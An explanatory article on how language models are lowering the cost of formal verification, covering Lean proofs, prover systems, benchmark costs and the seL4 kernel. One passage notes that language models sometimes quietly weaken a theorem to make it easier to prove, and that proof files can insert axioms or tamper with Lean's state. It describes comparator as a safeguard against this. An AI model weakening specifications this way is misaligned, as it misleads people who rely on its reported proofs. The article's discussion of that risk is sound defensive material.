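# AI-written proofs and the cost of formal verification

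## What formal verification costs, and the claim that AI will lower it

Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. The system, or "artifact", is usually a program, but it can also be a chip design, a mathematical theorem or a neural network. Testing checks a program's results on some inputs, while a proof covers every input, including those nobody thought to test.

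Since the 1960s, computer scientists have built tools that check proofs written in a formal language. Nicolaas de Bruijn introduced one of them, Automath, in 1967. Coq (1984, now Rocq) and Isabelle (1986) are still in use, along with the younger Lean. The tools work, but the proofs have taken a lot of work to write. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by one of the developers of a verified compiler, gives examples. CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that it translates programs correctly, took about three person-years. The Feit–Thompson theorem, a result in algebra, took six years to formalize. The seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, took about twenty person-years.

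Language models are quickly changing the cost of formal verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. But the same kind of model also writes a growing share of the world's software, so there is more to verify. Verification can keep up only if the cost of proofs falls fast enough.

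### A small program and its proof

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant. People or language models write proofs in it, and the software checks them.

```lean
def double : Nat → Nat
  | 0     => 0
  | n + 1 => double n + 2

theorem double_eq (n : Nat) : double n = 2 * n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ n ih =>
    simp only [double]
    omega
```

The first three lines are the program. It doubles a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) the slow way: the double of 0 is 0, and the double of n + 1 is the double of n, plus 2. The line that begins with `theorem` contains the specification, the formal statement of what someone wants to prove about the program. Here, the specification is that the program returns 2 times n for every n. Everything after `by` is the proof.

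The proof is a list of tactics, which are commands that each perform one or more steps of a proof. The `induction` tactic splits the claim into two goals: the program is right for 0, and if it is right for some n, it is also right for n + 1. (Lean's official tutorial uses the same tactic on a small theorem about addition and gets the same pair of goals.) The tactic `rfl` proves the case of 0 by computing both sides. For the other goal, Lean supplies an assumption, `ih`, which states that double n = 2 * n. Then `simp only [double]` runs the program one step, which turns the goal into double n + 2 = 2 * (n + 1), and `omega`, a procedure for simple whole-number arithmetic, proves that goal using `ih`.

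Nobody has to trust these tactics. Each one produces a term, a piece of proof in Lean's core logic that includes every small step, and a small separate program called the kernel accepts or rejects that term. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel does nothing except check proof terms, so a bug in a tactic cannot make Lean as a whole unsound. A bug in `omega` would make some proofs fail that should succeed, but it could not make the kernel accept a false theorem.

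### Why a proof is hard to find and easy to check

Suppose a programmer now rewrites `double` so that it carries a running total, which is a common way to make such functions run better.

```lean
def go : Nat → Nat → Nat
  | 0,     total => total
  | n + 1, total => go n (total + 2)

def double (n : Nat) : Nat := go n 0
```

The program still doubles its input, and the specification has not changed, but the old proof fails. Induction supplies an assumption about `go n 0`, which does not cover `go n 2`, the case the program reaches after one step. We first have to prove the more general statement that `go n total` equals `total + 2 * n` for *every* starting total. A statement proved on the way to the main theorem is called a lemma. This one is easy to prove by induction, and the theorem follows by setting the total to 0. But the lemma appears in neither the program nor the theorem, so someone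 has to think of it, and a large verification needs a great many lemmas.

Church and Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Blind search for proofs is also hopeless in practice. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) points out that a proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Checking a candidate is much easier. The paper's example is Metamath, a proof system with a checker that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

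The same paper gives a calculation of how much a good lemma can reduce the search for a proof. If a search through proofs of length 2n takes 2²ⁿ tries, two separate searches for proofs of length n take only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For n = 20, that is about two million tries instead of about a trillion. The calculation assumes that someone already knows where to split the proof in half, which can be the hard part, as the running-total example shows.

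This gap between finding and checking lets people use a prover that they do not trust. A language-model prover is a language model, alone or in an agent loop, that writes proofs for a proof assistant to check. Any number of its attempts can be wrong, because one valid proof is enough and the proof assistant's kernel will identify it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) compares this to looking for a needle in a haystack, since a needle is far easier to recognize than to find. People need to understand the few hundred lines of the kernel, but not the proof.

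The Lean manual's page on validating proofs puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones. A proof file can contain `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. It can also add an axiom that makes the theorem trivial, or run code that tampers with Lean's state while Lean builds the file. The essay on machine-checked proofs warns that language models sometimes quietly weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. For high-risk cases, the Lean manual recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator then builds the proposed proof inside a sandbox, replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and confirms that it proves the theorem in the trusted file.

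Even then the user relies on Lean's logic, the code of the kernel, comparator and its sandbox, and the statement in the trusted file. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a checked proof to establish what it is supposed to. It is tiny for `double`, but for a program on a real processor it also includes a description of the processor.

### The five costs

The price of a verification has five parts.

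1. Writing the specification. For `double` this took one line, but for a database or a web browser it would be a project of its own. Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean, suggests a shortcut. As De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, explains, a slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification of a fast one. The slow `double` could do that for the version with the running total.

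2. Modelling the machine or language. `double` escaped this cost, since programs in Lean already have a mathematical meaning inside Lean. C programs and machine code do not, and somebody has to write a mathematical description of every instruction they use. The size of the job depends on the machine. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, calls x86, the instruction set of most PCs, notably harder to model than RISC-V, a newer open design. Leip's team took on x86 anyway, because so many deployed systems run on it. A proof about the final machine code also takes the compiler out of the trusted base.

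3. Finding the proof. This is where the person-years have gone.

4. Checking the proof. This takes computer time and almost no human time, and it grows with the length of the proof.

5. Repairing the proof when the code changes. The rewrite of `double` is an example. De Moura adds that proofs which lean on heuristic solvers often break when the solver gets an update, or when a developer rewords a specification without changing its meaning. A team can write a specification once and reuse a machine model for years, but it pays for repair as long as people keep editing the software.

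AI can most clearly lower the cost of finding proofs, because the kernel catches every mistake in them. Repairing a proof is largely the same job with an old proof to start from, so it should get cheaper too. But the kernel cannot detect a wrong specification, and it will accept a proof based on a machine model that matches no real processor. Language models can draft both the specification and the machine model, and Leip's project does pair frontier models with human experts. But both belong to the trusted base, so someone competent still has to review the drafts. AI does not reduce the work of checking a given proof, because the kernel does the same work whoever wrote it. If language models write longer proofs than people would, that work will increase.

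### Kleppmann's prediction

In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream in software engineering. *Prediction* (Kleppmann 2025) argues that for most software, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the expected cost of the proofs that would eliminate them. Users bear much of the cost of bugs, so developers have even less reason to pay for proofs. Writing the proofs is also slow and takes PhD-level training, and Kleppmann's "wild guess" is that a few hundred people in the world can do it.

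The argument starts with proof writing, which language models could do fairly well by late 2025 with a specialist guiding them. Kleppmann expected full automation within a few years, and evidence since then mostly supports this. In February 2026 the compiler developer who wrote the essay on machine-checked proofs asked Claude to prove that one stage of CertiRocq, a verified compiler, is correct. The proof took about four days and 7,800 lines of Rocq. A comparable proof had taken the developer several months by hand. The comparison somewhat overstates Claude's ability, because Claude could imitate the earlier proof. The developer also chose each goal and explained the reasoning in a few places where Claude got stuck, but wrote none of the proof code. De Moura describes a similar case from mathematics, in which one mathematician with an AI agent formalized the prime number theorem in three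 weeks, in 25,000 lines of Lean. The previous formalization took dozens of contributors more than a year.

Kleppmann next argues that the model's errors do no harm here, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again. This is right about proofs, for the reasons above. Kleppmann adds that the checker is itself verified, which took longer to become true for Lean. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second complete checker for Lean, written in Lean, and proves parts of the kernel correct. This checker can handle all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and runs 20% to 50% slower than the original. Slides from Lean (2026) list further independent kernels, including two in Rust. In an October interview for *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), de Moura counted two verified checkers and expected a third soon. If a user ran all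 of these checkers, a false theorem would have to get past every one, so the kernel looks like the least worrying part of the trusted base.

AI could also increase demand for formal verification. AI-written code needs some kind of review, and Kleppmann, in *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, a newsletter note on the same argument, observes that careful review by hand takes most of the time that the AI saved. A proof would let people use the code without reading it. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, adds that once writing programs is very fast, the remaining business gains are in making sure they are correct.

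The demand for verification is real, but verified software has to compete with unverified software, which AI also makes cheaper. De Moura mentions a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with parallel AI agents in two weeks for under $20,000. It could compile Linux but had no proof of correctness. CompCert, a C compiler with such a proof, took three person-years. CompCert predates language models, and a verified compiler would cost much less today, but there will also be many more unverified ones.

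Finally, Kleppmann argues that once proofs are automatic, the difficulty moves to writing a specification that captures the properties people care about. Kleppmann counts this as progress, because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. AI could also help by translating between formal and ordinary language, and Kleppmann considers the risk of losing subtleties in translation manageable.

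*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) makes the most optimistic version of this point. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to hundreds of pages, but the theorem's statement is short. A human can check that the Lean statement matches the theorem and leave checking the proof to Lean's kernel. Miranda thinks that most of what people care about, including love, could be treated this way.

This seems basically right for mathematics. Software is harder, because a short specification may leave out most of what the program is meant to do. De Moura reports that Claude, with little human guidance, converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. That theorem is useful and fits in a few lines, but a "compressor" that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. The Lean version does compress files, and it passed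 the library's existing tests, but proving that it implements the zlib format requires a specification of that format.

A year later the prediction has held up well. Keles writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that AI has made formal verification mainstream, but complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that systems with the label still have bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at the verification company Runtime Verification, report in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specification, as Kleppmann expected, and also to modelling and the choice of abstractions. Kleppmann's post does not discuss modelling or repair, and leaving out repair is a large omission for software that changes every week.

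### The older version of the idea

Before Kleppmann, the AI safety researchers Tegmark and Omohundro had made a more ambitious form of this argument. In September 2023 they proposed that powerful AI systems run only as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. The host computer checks the proof before running the software. George Necula and Peter Lee had introduced the idea in 1996 for much simpler programs. Under the 2023 proposal, AI would discover the algorithms, write the code and find the proofs. Humans would control the specification, with AI assistance, and no AI would write the proof checker. The approach is attractive because a proof is equally good whoever supplies it, so even a superintelligent system with bad intentions cannot prove a false theorem. Tegmark and Omohundro doubted that anyone could verify large neural networks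 directly, so they hoped to extract what the networks had learned and turn it into ordinary code.

Dalrymple and colleagues generalized this in 2024 under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Their scheme has a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces the guarantee. Building the world model is the most extreme case of the modelling cost, since the model may have to cover people as well as processors.

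Their paper also contains an early form of the claim about scaling, that automated theorem proving "might also scale with further progress in AI more generally". They argue that a developer has to repeat a thorough programme of safety tests for every new AI system, but once good specifications and verification methods exist, each further system should cost much less to verify. They acknowledge that specifications get harder to write as AI systems work in more open-ended settings. Nobody knows, for example, how to specify formally that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. They hope that AI will help here too, for instance by finding cases where two candidate specifications disagree.

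### Symmetric scaling

Symmetric scaling is the hypothesis that AI progress lowers the cost of proof at least as fast as it increases how much has to be proved. If the hypothesis is false, verification could fall behind AI even as proofs get cheaper.

Roughly, the yearly cost of formal verification is the amount of software that needs verifying multiplied by the cost of verifying each unit. If AI makes that amount ten times as large, the total will rise unless the unit cost falls by at least 90%.

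But c is the sum of five parts, and AI does not lower them all equally. Suppose, for illustration, that finding the proof makes up 80% of c, and that AI reduces this part to zero while the other four stay the same. Then c falls to a fifth of what it was, but further progress in theorem proving cannot lower it any more. If A has grown tenfold in the meantime, the total cost has doubled. So the hypothesis depends heavily on the other four costs, which get less attention.

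The claim that AI will lower the cost of formal verification would be stronger if the cost per line of verified code kept falling as programs got larger, or if a program ten times the size took about the same number of human hours. It would also be stronger if AI models could repair proofs unaided after ordinary code changes, or if projects could reuse machine models and libraries from earlier ones. De Moura expects large systems to gain the most from verification, because components with proofs against a shared specification fit together without new surprises, whereas testing two components separately tells you little about how they work together.

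It would count against the hypothesis if human hours rose in proportion to program size, if specifications grew about as long as the code they describe, or if the proof-to-code ratio (lines of proof divided by lines of code verified) climbed steeply as programs grew. That ratio is harder to interpret when AI writes the proofs, because a model can write a thousand clumsy lines for very little money where a person would have written fifty good ones. A project that needs only a week of someone's time can also still be expensive if it uses an enormous amount of computing. And there may be important artifacts, perhaps including AI systems themselves, for which nobody can write an adequate specification, whatever the budget.

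One impressive proof shows only that c has fallen for one kind of artifact. The hypothesis compares two rates of change, so testing it requires prices for similar work at different sizes or dates.

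## How language-model provers find proofs: the systems built for competition mathematics

Researchers have mostly developed language-model provers on problems from mathematics competitions. The problems are hard, but each can be stated in a few lines of Lean, and Lean's kernel checks whether a proof is correct. The two main benchmarks have been miniF2F and PutnamBench. miniF2F has 488 problems from school competitions, up to the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and developers keep the 244 problems in its test set out of training. PutnamBench has 672 problems from the Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition in which the median score is typically zero.

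Tsoukalas (2024), who helped create PutnamBench, reported at its release in July 2024 that existing methods had solved only one of its 640 Lean problems. Two years later, a prover had solved the whole collection. Provers differ mainly in how much of a proof they write before Lean checks it and in what they do after a failure.

### The price of a checked proof

Suppose each attempt at a proof costs c and succeeds with probability p, regardless of earlier attempts. Let N be the average number of attempts until one succeeds. The prover always makes a first attempt, and if that fails, which happens with probability 1 − p, it needs N more on average. So N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. A checked proof therefore costs c/p on average. If an attempt costs ten cents and one in fifty succeeds, a proof costs $5 on average.

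Developers can lower c/p by making attempts cheaper or more likely to succeed. *Numina Fuse* (2026), which describes a system for translating mathematics into Lean, compares language models on 52 lemmas by dividing all spending, including failed attempts, by the number of lemmas solved. This cost per solved lemma differed more than tenfold between models of similar accuracy. The system therefore uses cheap models to search for proofs and an expensive model only to direct them.

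The formula gives no cost per proof when p is zero. For example, *h1* (2026) tested a prover on several questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and all sixteen runs on one of them timed out.

### One tactic at a time

The oldest of these methods builds a proof one tactic at a time, and Lean checks every step. The best-known example is AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July 2024. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) described the full method sixteen months later.

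At any point in a proof, Lean can print the open goals and the available assumptions. AlphaProof's neural network reads that text and produces a few tactics to try, along with an estimate of how many steps remain. A search adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, then repeats three steps:

1. Start at the theorem and follow the most promising tactics to a position that the search has not yet explored.
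2. Get new tactics for that position from the network and run them in Lean. Discard the ones that fail, and merge the ones that lead to the same place.
3. Pass the network's estimate for the new position back along the path, so that the tactics leading to good positions score higher next time.

The most promising tactic a is roughly the one with the highest value of

Q(a) + w · P(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1)

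Here Q(a) estimates how close tactic a brings the proof to its end, P(a) reflects the probability the network assigns to a, N counts the search's visits to this position, n(a) counts the visits in which the search tried a, and w is a weight. The second term shrinks each time the search tries a, so the search eventually tries tactics it has neglected. With the settings that Hubert and colleagues list, Q is 1 for a tactic that seems to leave one step and about 0.5 for one that seems to leave seventy.

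Some tactics produce several goals, as `induction` did for `double`. AlphaProof has to prove all of them, so it works first on the one that looks hardest, because proving the others is useless if it can't prove that one.

A bad tactic in this method wastes only one step, not the whole proof, but without good guidance the search has too many possible tactics to try. HyperTree Proof Search, a 2022 system of this type, proved 41% of miniF2F's test half. AlphaProof proved 96.3% of a corrected version with two minutes per problem on one TPU, Google's AI chip. The difference seems to come more from training than from the search procedure.

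### Whole proofs, many times over

A language model can also write an entire proof in one go. If Lean rejects it, the prover discards it and samples another. Developers report the result as pass@k, the share of problems with at least one valid proof among k attempts.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually complete figures for a 671-billion-parameter model of this kind. On the test half of miniF2F, the model solved 61.9% of problems with one attempt each, 82.4% with 32, 86.6% with 1,024 and 88.9% with 8,192. If every problem had the same 61.9% chance of being solved per attempt, five attempts would have solved more than 99% of them, so the chance of success must vary enormously between problems. The model solves most problems within a few attempts but can fail thousands of times on the rest. Going from 32 attempts to 8,192 multiplied the maximum computation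 by 256 and solved about sixteen more problems.

The same model can write Lean code directly or reason in ordinary language first. Reasoning makes the average attempt about nine times as long (6,752 tokens, or word fragments, against 762), but the model solves more problems with fewer tokens overall. With reasoning, it solved 82.4% of problems in 32 attempts each, using about 216,000 tokens per problem, while without reasoning it solved 78.3% in 8,192 attempts each, using about 6.2 million. Raising the chance that an attempt succeeds (p) therefore helped far more here than lowering the cost of an attempt (c).

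PutnamBench was much harder for the model. It solved 22 of 658 problems with 32 attempts each and 49 with 1,024. *Beyond the Library* (2026) estimates that 1,024 attempts at one problem cost about $18.30 in rented computing. Ren and colleagues could run 649 of the problems on their version of Lean, so making 1,024 attempts at each would have cost nearly $12,000, or about $240 for each problem solved.

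### Reinforcement learning with Lean's verdict as the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. For most kinds of writing, scoring is the hard part, but a proof assistant scores proofs automatically. A plausible argument with a gap gets no credit.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned from a simple reward of 1 if Lean accepted a proof and 0 otherwise. Each round of training took 256 theorems and sampled 32 attempted proofs of each, and the algorithm compared each attempt with the other 31 for the same theorem. The model learns nothing from this comparison if all 32 fail, so the developers chose theorems that were difficult but within the model's reach.

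AlphaProof needed far more theorems than people had written in Lean. Its network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on 300,000 examples of human tactics from Mathlib. DeepMind then used a version of its Gemini model to translate about one million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements, with multiple translations of each problem. In a test of this process, called autoformalization, the translator got only 60% of a sample of 50 IMO problems right.

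Mistranslated problems mattered little for training, because they are still mathematical statements and Lean can check proofs of them. AlphaProof received each statement with a random instruction to prove or disprove it, and learned from its successes either way. It got more search time on statements it had previously failed to prove or disprove, and stopped retrying the ones it had disproved. Someone who wants to verify a particular program, however, needs the statement to be correct.

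The main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips for 20 days, and the translation took another 100,000. The final network solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 search steps each, a share that earlier versions could not reach even with far more search. Training therefore uses a large amount of compute once to raise p on every later problem.

The full price per proof is F/m + c/p, where F is the cost of training and m is the number of proofs the model eventually produces. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) reports that generating its training data, which is one part of F, took 48 graphics processors about 20 days. Renting them for that long would cost $122,000 to $146,000. This adds more than $120 to the price of each proof if the model produces a thousand proofs, or 12 to 15 cents if it produces a million.

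### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

Here is an outline of a proof that 6 divides the product of any three consecutive natural numbers:

```lean
theorem six_dvd (n : Nat) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  have h2 : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by sorry
  have h3 : 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by sorry
  omega
```

The two `have` lines state lemmas, and `sorry` is a placeholder for their proofs. Lean can already check the last line, which derives the theorem from the lemmas, so the prover can confirm that the lemmas are sufficient before trying to prove them. It can then work on each one separately.

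Checking each step, rather than only the finished proof, can greatly reduce how much a model has to write. Suppose that a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. If Lean checks only the finished proof, all ten steps must be right at once, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts on average. Each attempt contains ten steps, so the model writes 10,240 steps. If Lean checks each step and the prover keeps the correct ones, each step takes two tries on average, and the model writes 20 steps.

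The same effect appears in Tegmark and Omohundro's calculation about splitting a proof in half. In both cases someone has to find the split, but a prover can be quite bad at this and still benefit. If only one outline in ten is usable, and the prover wastes 20 tries on each bad one, the total is still only about 200 tries. But the advantage shrinks as models improve. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will get all ten right on about 90% of its attempts, so splitting would hardly help.

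Ren and colleagues used splitting to make training data. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, wrote outlines like the one above, and a small 7-billion-parameter prover filled in the gaps, using earlier lemmas as assumptions when proving later ones. The developers looked for problems that the small prover could not solve whole but could solve in pieces. They joined the pieces into complete proofs, added DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, and trained the large model on the few hundred resulting examples. On miniF2F's practice half, the general model and the small prover together solved 90.2% of problems, compared with 91.0% for the finished 671-billion-parameter model. Both had trained on problems from that half, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of splitting than of how either would do on new problems.

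Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, combines splitting with tree search. *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes how a language model first writes an informal proof and breaks it into lemmas with very short proofs. The model then translates the lemma statements into Lean and corrects them using Lean's error messages. Aristotle tries to prove the lemmas with a search similar to AlphaProof's, but its search uses a model with more than 200 billion parameters, compared with AlphaProof's 3 billion. If the theorem remains unproved, the language model keeps the lemmas that were proved and proposes new ones.

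Translation into Lean also catches bad reasoning. Aristotle's informal argument for one IMO problem treated a sequence that decreases at some point as one that decreases forever. The mistake disappeared when the system had to write the argument in Lean. Aristotle solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems, a gold-medal result. Harmonic has not published how much computing this took, so c/p cannot be calculated.

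Aristotle's search can also try to prove the negation of a goal, which stops it from wasting time on false lemmas. It found four false exercises this way in a Lean textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao. *Euclean* (2026) gave Aristotle 100 geometry problems that software had translated into Lean. Aristotle proved 25 and left 19 undecided. The other 56 had statements that were false or badly translated.

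### Training on a single problem

If p is close to zero, more attempts waste money, so AlphaProof trains again, this time on the problem and variants of it. Gemini writes simpler versions, more general versions, possible lemmas and analogous problems, then uses the most promising to generate more. After up to fifteen rounds, it has produced hundreds of thousands of variants. AlphaProof then repeats its reinforcement learning on the variants and the original problem until it finds a proof or runs out of budget.

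At the 2024 IMO, this method solved three of the five problems outside geometry, with two to three days of computing for each. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Together with a separate geometry program, DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

The table gives the share of problems that AlphaProof solved at different budgets. The last two rows include training on variants.

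| Average computing per problem | miniF2F, test half | Past IMO problems | PutnamBench, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The budget grows by a factor of 360,000 from the first row to the last, while the share of Putnam problems solved only doubles. That might be a reasonable trade for a famous theorem, but nobody would verify ordinary software this way.

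Aristotle does something similar, but it retrains on records of its own attempts at the problem and its lemmas, so it needs no separate supply of variants. Harmonic found this especially useful for unfamiliar definitions with few existing theorems about them. Verifying a new program usually involves such definitions too.

### Coding agents that read the error messages

A coding agent is a general-purpose language model that can open and edit files and run commands. To prove a theorem, it writes a proof, compiles it with Lean, reads the errors, edits the proof and compiles again. Each failure gives the model information for the next try, whereas simple resampling discards failed attempts. The chance of success can rise as the agent works, in which case c/p with a fixed p overestimates the cost. The chance can also fall if the agent gets stuck on a bad idea.

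*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal verification company Galois, reports an early hands-on test from 2025. A Galois researcher had tried some models built to prove Lean theorems and found that none really helped, because proving a stated theorem is only part of the job. Someone also has to choose the concepts, express them in Lean, break up the big theorems and work out why things fail. So the researcher tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a 2009 paper the researcher had co-written about concurrent programs.

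The agent made a plan and worked through it in stages. The researcher acted as "project manager" and wrote almost no Lean by hand. About halfway through the plan, the project had 2,535 lines of Lean. Usually the agent got a change roughly right and needed another round or two of guidance. Fairly often it repeated itself without making progress, especially when a core definition had to change. The worst errors were rare misunderstandings that caused no error message. The agent wrote these into the comments, and when it read the comments later, it treated them as correct.

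The researcher thought those errors had probably made the project take longer than it would have by hand. The researcher also trusted the theorems, which Lean had checked, more than the definitions, which someone would still have to audit. This was one person's experience with one paper.

Competition problems suit coding agents better, since the definitions already exist. In December 2025, Patel (*The Three Horsemen*) gave off-the-shelf agents a short prompt that amounted to "replace the `sorry` with a valid proof". With no special training or search, the best setup solved 213 PutnamBench problems, more than four times as many as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved eight months earlier. Extra Lean tools and hints made very little difference, although Galois had found a Lean tool quite helpful, perhaps because its project had many files and definitions to keep track of.

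### PutnamBench and miniF2F at the end of 2026

Both benchmarks are now essentially solved. AlphaProof's best result on miniF2F left one of the 244 test problems unsolved. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025) reports that its prover reached 637 of 672 PutnamBench problems on December 22, 2025, when the previous best was 462 of 660. The company reported 668 two weeks later. According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), the prover finished the benchmark in August 2026.

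Aleph's average proof had 924 lines and 18 theorems or lemmas, and took 2,538 calls to Lean. The average cost was about $74 per problem, with a range from $0.09 to $1,469. The published averages imply that the last four problems cost around $1,000 each, again because p varies so much between problems. Aleph also found errors in the Lean statements of 28 problems, about 4% of a collection that experts had written carefully and many teams had used.

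The cheapest results come from ordinary models run in a simple loop. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public proving service that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model that anyone can download, without further training for proofs. The service solved 670 of the 672 problems for 17 cents each, including failed attempts.

| Date | Prover | PutnamBench problems solved | Cost per problem | Source |
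|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Best of several methods | 1 of 640 | not given | Tsoukalas |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 49 of 658 | about $18 (later estimate) | Ren and colleagues; *Beyond the Library* |
| December 2025 | Off-the-shelf coding agent | 213 | not given | Patel |
| December 2025 | Aleph Prover | 637 of 672 | about $54 | Logical Intelligence |
| August 2026 | Aleph Prover | 672 of 672 | about $74 | Logical Intelligence |
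| November 2026 | Eureka | 670 of 672 | $0.17 | Ganguly and colleagues |

The cost per solved problem fell from about $240 to 17 cents in nineteen months, a factor of roughly 1,400. The exact factor means little because one price is for rented hardware and the other uses DeepSeek's off-peak token rates. DeepSeek charges very little for text the model has already processed, but even at ten times that rate, Eureka's cost would be 45 cents per problem, still an enormous drop.

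Eureka's agent usually does its longest reasoning in the first third of a run, then tests small changes in Lean, up to 32 at a time. Checking in Lean still takes only 9% of the running time, while the language model takes 86%. If a run fails, a new one starts from the saved file and notes. The first run solved 85.7% of PutnamBench, and restarts raised that to 99.7%. The agent can hand parts of a problem to helpers, but it did so in only 8% of its successful proofs across eight benchmarks. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a stronger model has less need to split problems.

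Memorization could explain some of the score, because Putnam solutions have been public for decades, but it probably does not explain most of it. Eureka also solved all twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam, for about 32 cents each, and five of the six from the 2026 IMO. Axiom Math's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that a specialized system also solved all twelve 2025 Putnam problems, eight of them within exam time.

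Specialized training may also matter more than it seems. Eureka's developers did not train the model on proofs, but DeepSeek may well have, since it had built its own prover. The methods of 2024 and 2025 could then have become part of how general-purpose models are trained, with their cost shared among millions of other uses. Either way, people who want a proof no longer have to pay for the training themselves.

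The agent loop clearly matters too. Ganguly and colleagues compile scores on VERINA, a set of 189 small programs with specifications. General-purpose models that made up to 128 separate attempts scored 11% to 20%, and provers trained on mathematics scored 16% to 24%. Agents that revised their proofs after reading Lean's output all scored at least 84.7%, and Eureka proved 188 of the 189. Some of the agents used newer models, so the loop does not explain the whole difference. Even small models do well with feedback. *VERITAS* (2026) ran Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, two of the cheapest current models, on a benchmark of 244 theorems for less than one cent per theorem.

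Provers are now being tested on research mathematics. Aristotle found and verified the first proofs of some new results in number theory, and *Positivity and negativity for h-bases for n* (2026) presents new proofs that a mathematician developed after studying Aristotle's. Ganguly and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of AlphaProof Nexus, an agent that settled nine open Erdős problems. A plain loop between a language model and Lean solved the same nine, though it cost more on the hardest. The leading system on lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, a harder successor to the competition benchmarks, has proved 264 theorems. These include the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a famous geometry problem that mathematicians solved only recently.

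Most of these theorems still have an advantage that new software lacks, because lean-eval favors problems that have a published informal solution and can be stated mostly with definitions already in Mathlib. Eureka's results on StochBench, a benchmark about random processes, suggest how much the definitions matter. Eureka proved 111 of 114 theorems about objects defined in Lean's libraries or the benchmark itself. Where Mathlib had no definition and the statement could only assume some of the object's properties, it proved 243 of 336.

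## The seL4 kernel: twenty person-years of proof, and what language models can now prove of it

People who verify real programs usually have to write their own definitions, whereas competition problems take theirs from a library. The best-documented example is seL4, a small operating system kernel that researchers in Australia verified in Isabelle. Its proofs are public, and researchers have used them to measure how proof effort grows with size and, more recently, to test language models.

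An operating system's kernel has full control of the hardware, so a bug there can damage everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which keeps the code with this control as small as possible. It manages threads, messages between programs, interrupts, memory separation and access control, and leaves the rest, such as file systems, to ordinary programs. A program can use a resource only if it holds a capability for it, which works like an unforgeable ticket. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) describes a test on the mission computer of an autonomous Boeing helicopter. A team of attackers started with full control of a Linux system running on top of seL4 but could not break out and disturb the rest of the software.

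### What the team proved

The main theorem is functional correctness, which means that everything the C code can do is something its specification allows. The team proved this by refinement, working with three descriptions of the same kernel:

1. The abstract specification describes the effect of each operation and leaves out the method. It might let the scheduler choose any thread that is ready to run.
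2. The executable specification adds data structures and algorithms. It might keep the ready threads in queues and take the first thread from the queue with the highest priority.
3. The C code implements those queues with pointers.

To prove that a lower description refines the one above it, the team defines which states of one match which states of the other. They then show that whenever the lower description takes a step, the upper one can take a step that keeps the states matched. By induction, every run of the C code matches some run of the abstract specification.

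This argument fails in states that make no sense, such as one where a queue contains a thread that no longer exists. So the team also had to find invariants, which are facts that hold when the kernel starts and that every operation preserves. Many of the lemmas have the form {P} C {Q}, which means that if P is true before operation C runs, Q is true afterwards. For example, one lemma is that if the kernel's memory contains no dangling pointers (pointers to objects that no longer exist), it still contains none after the kernel swaps two valid capabilities.

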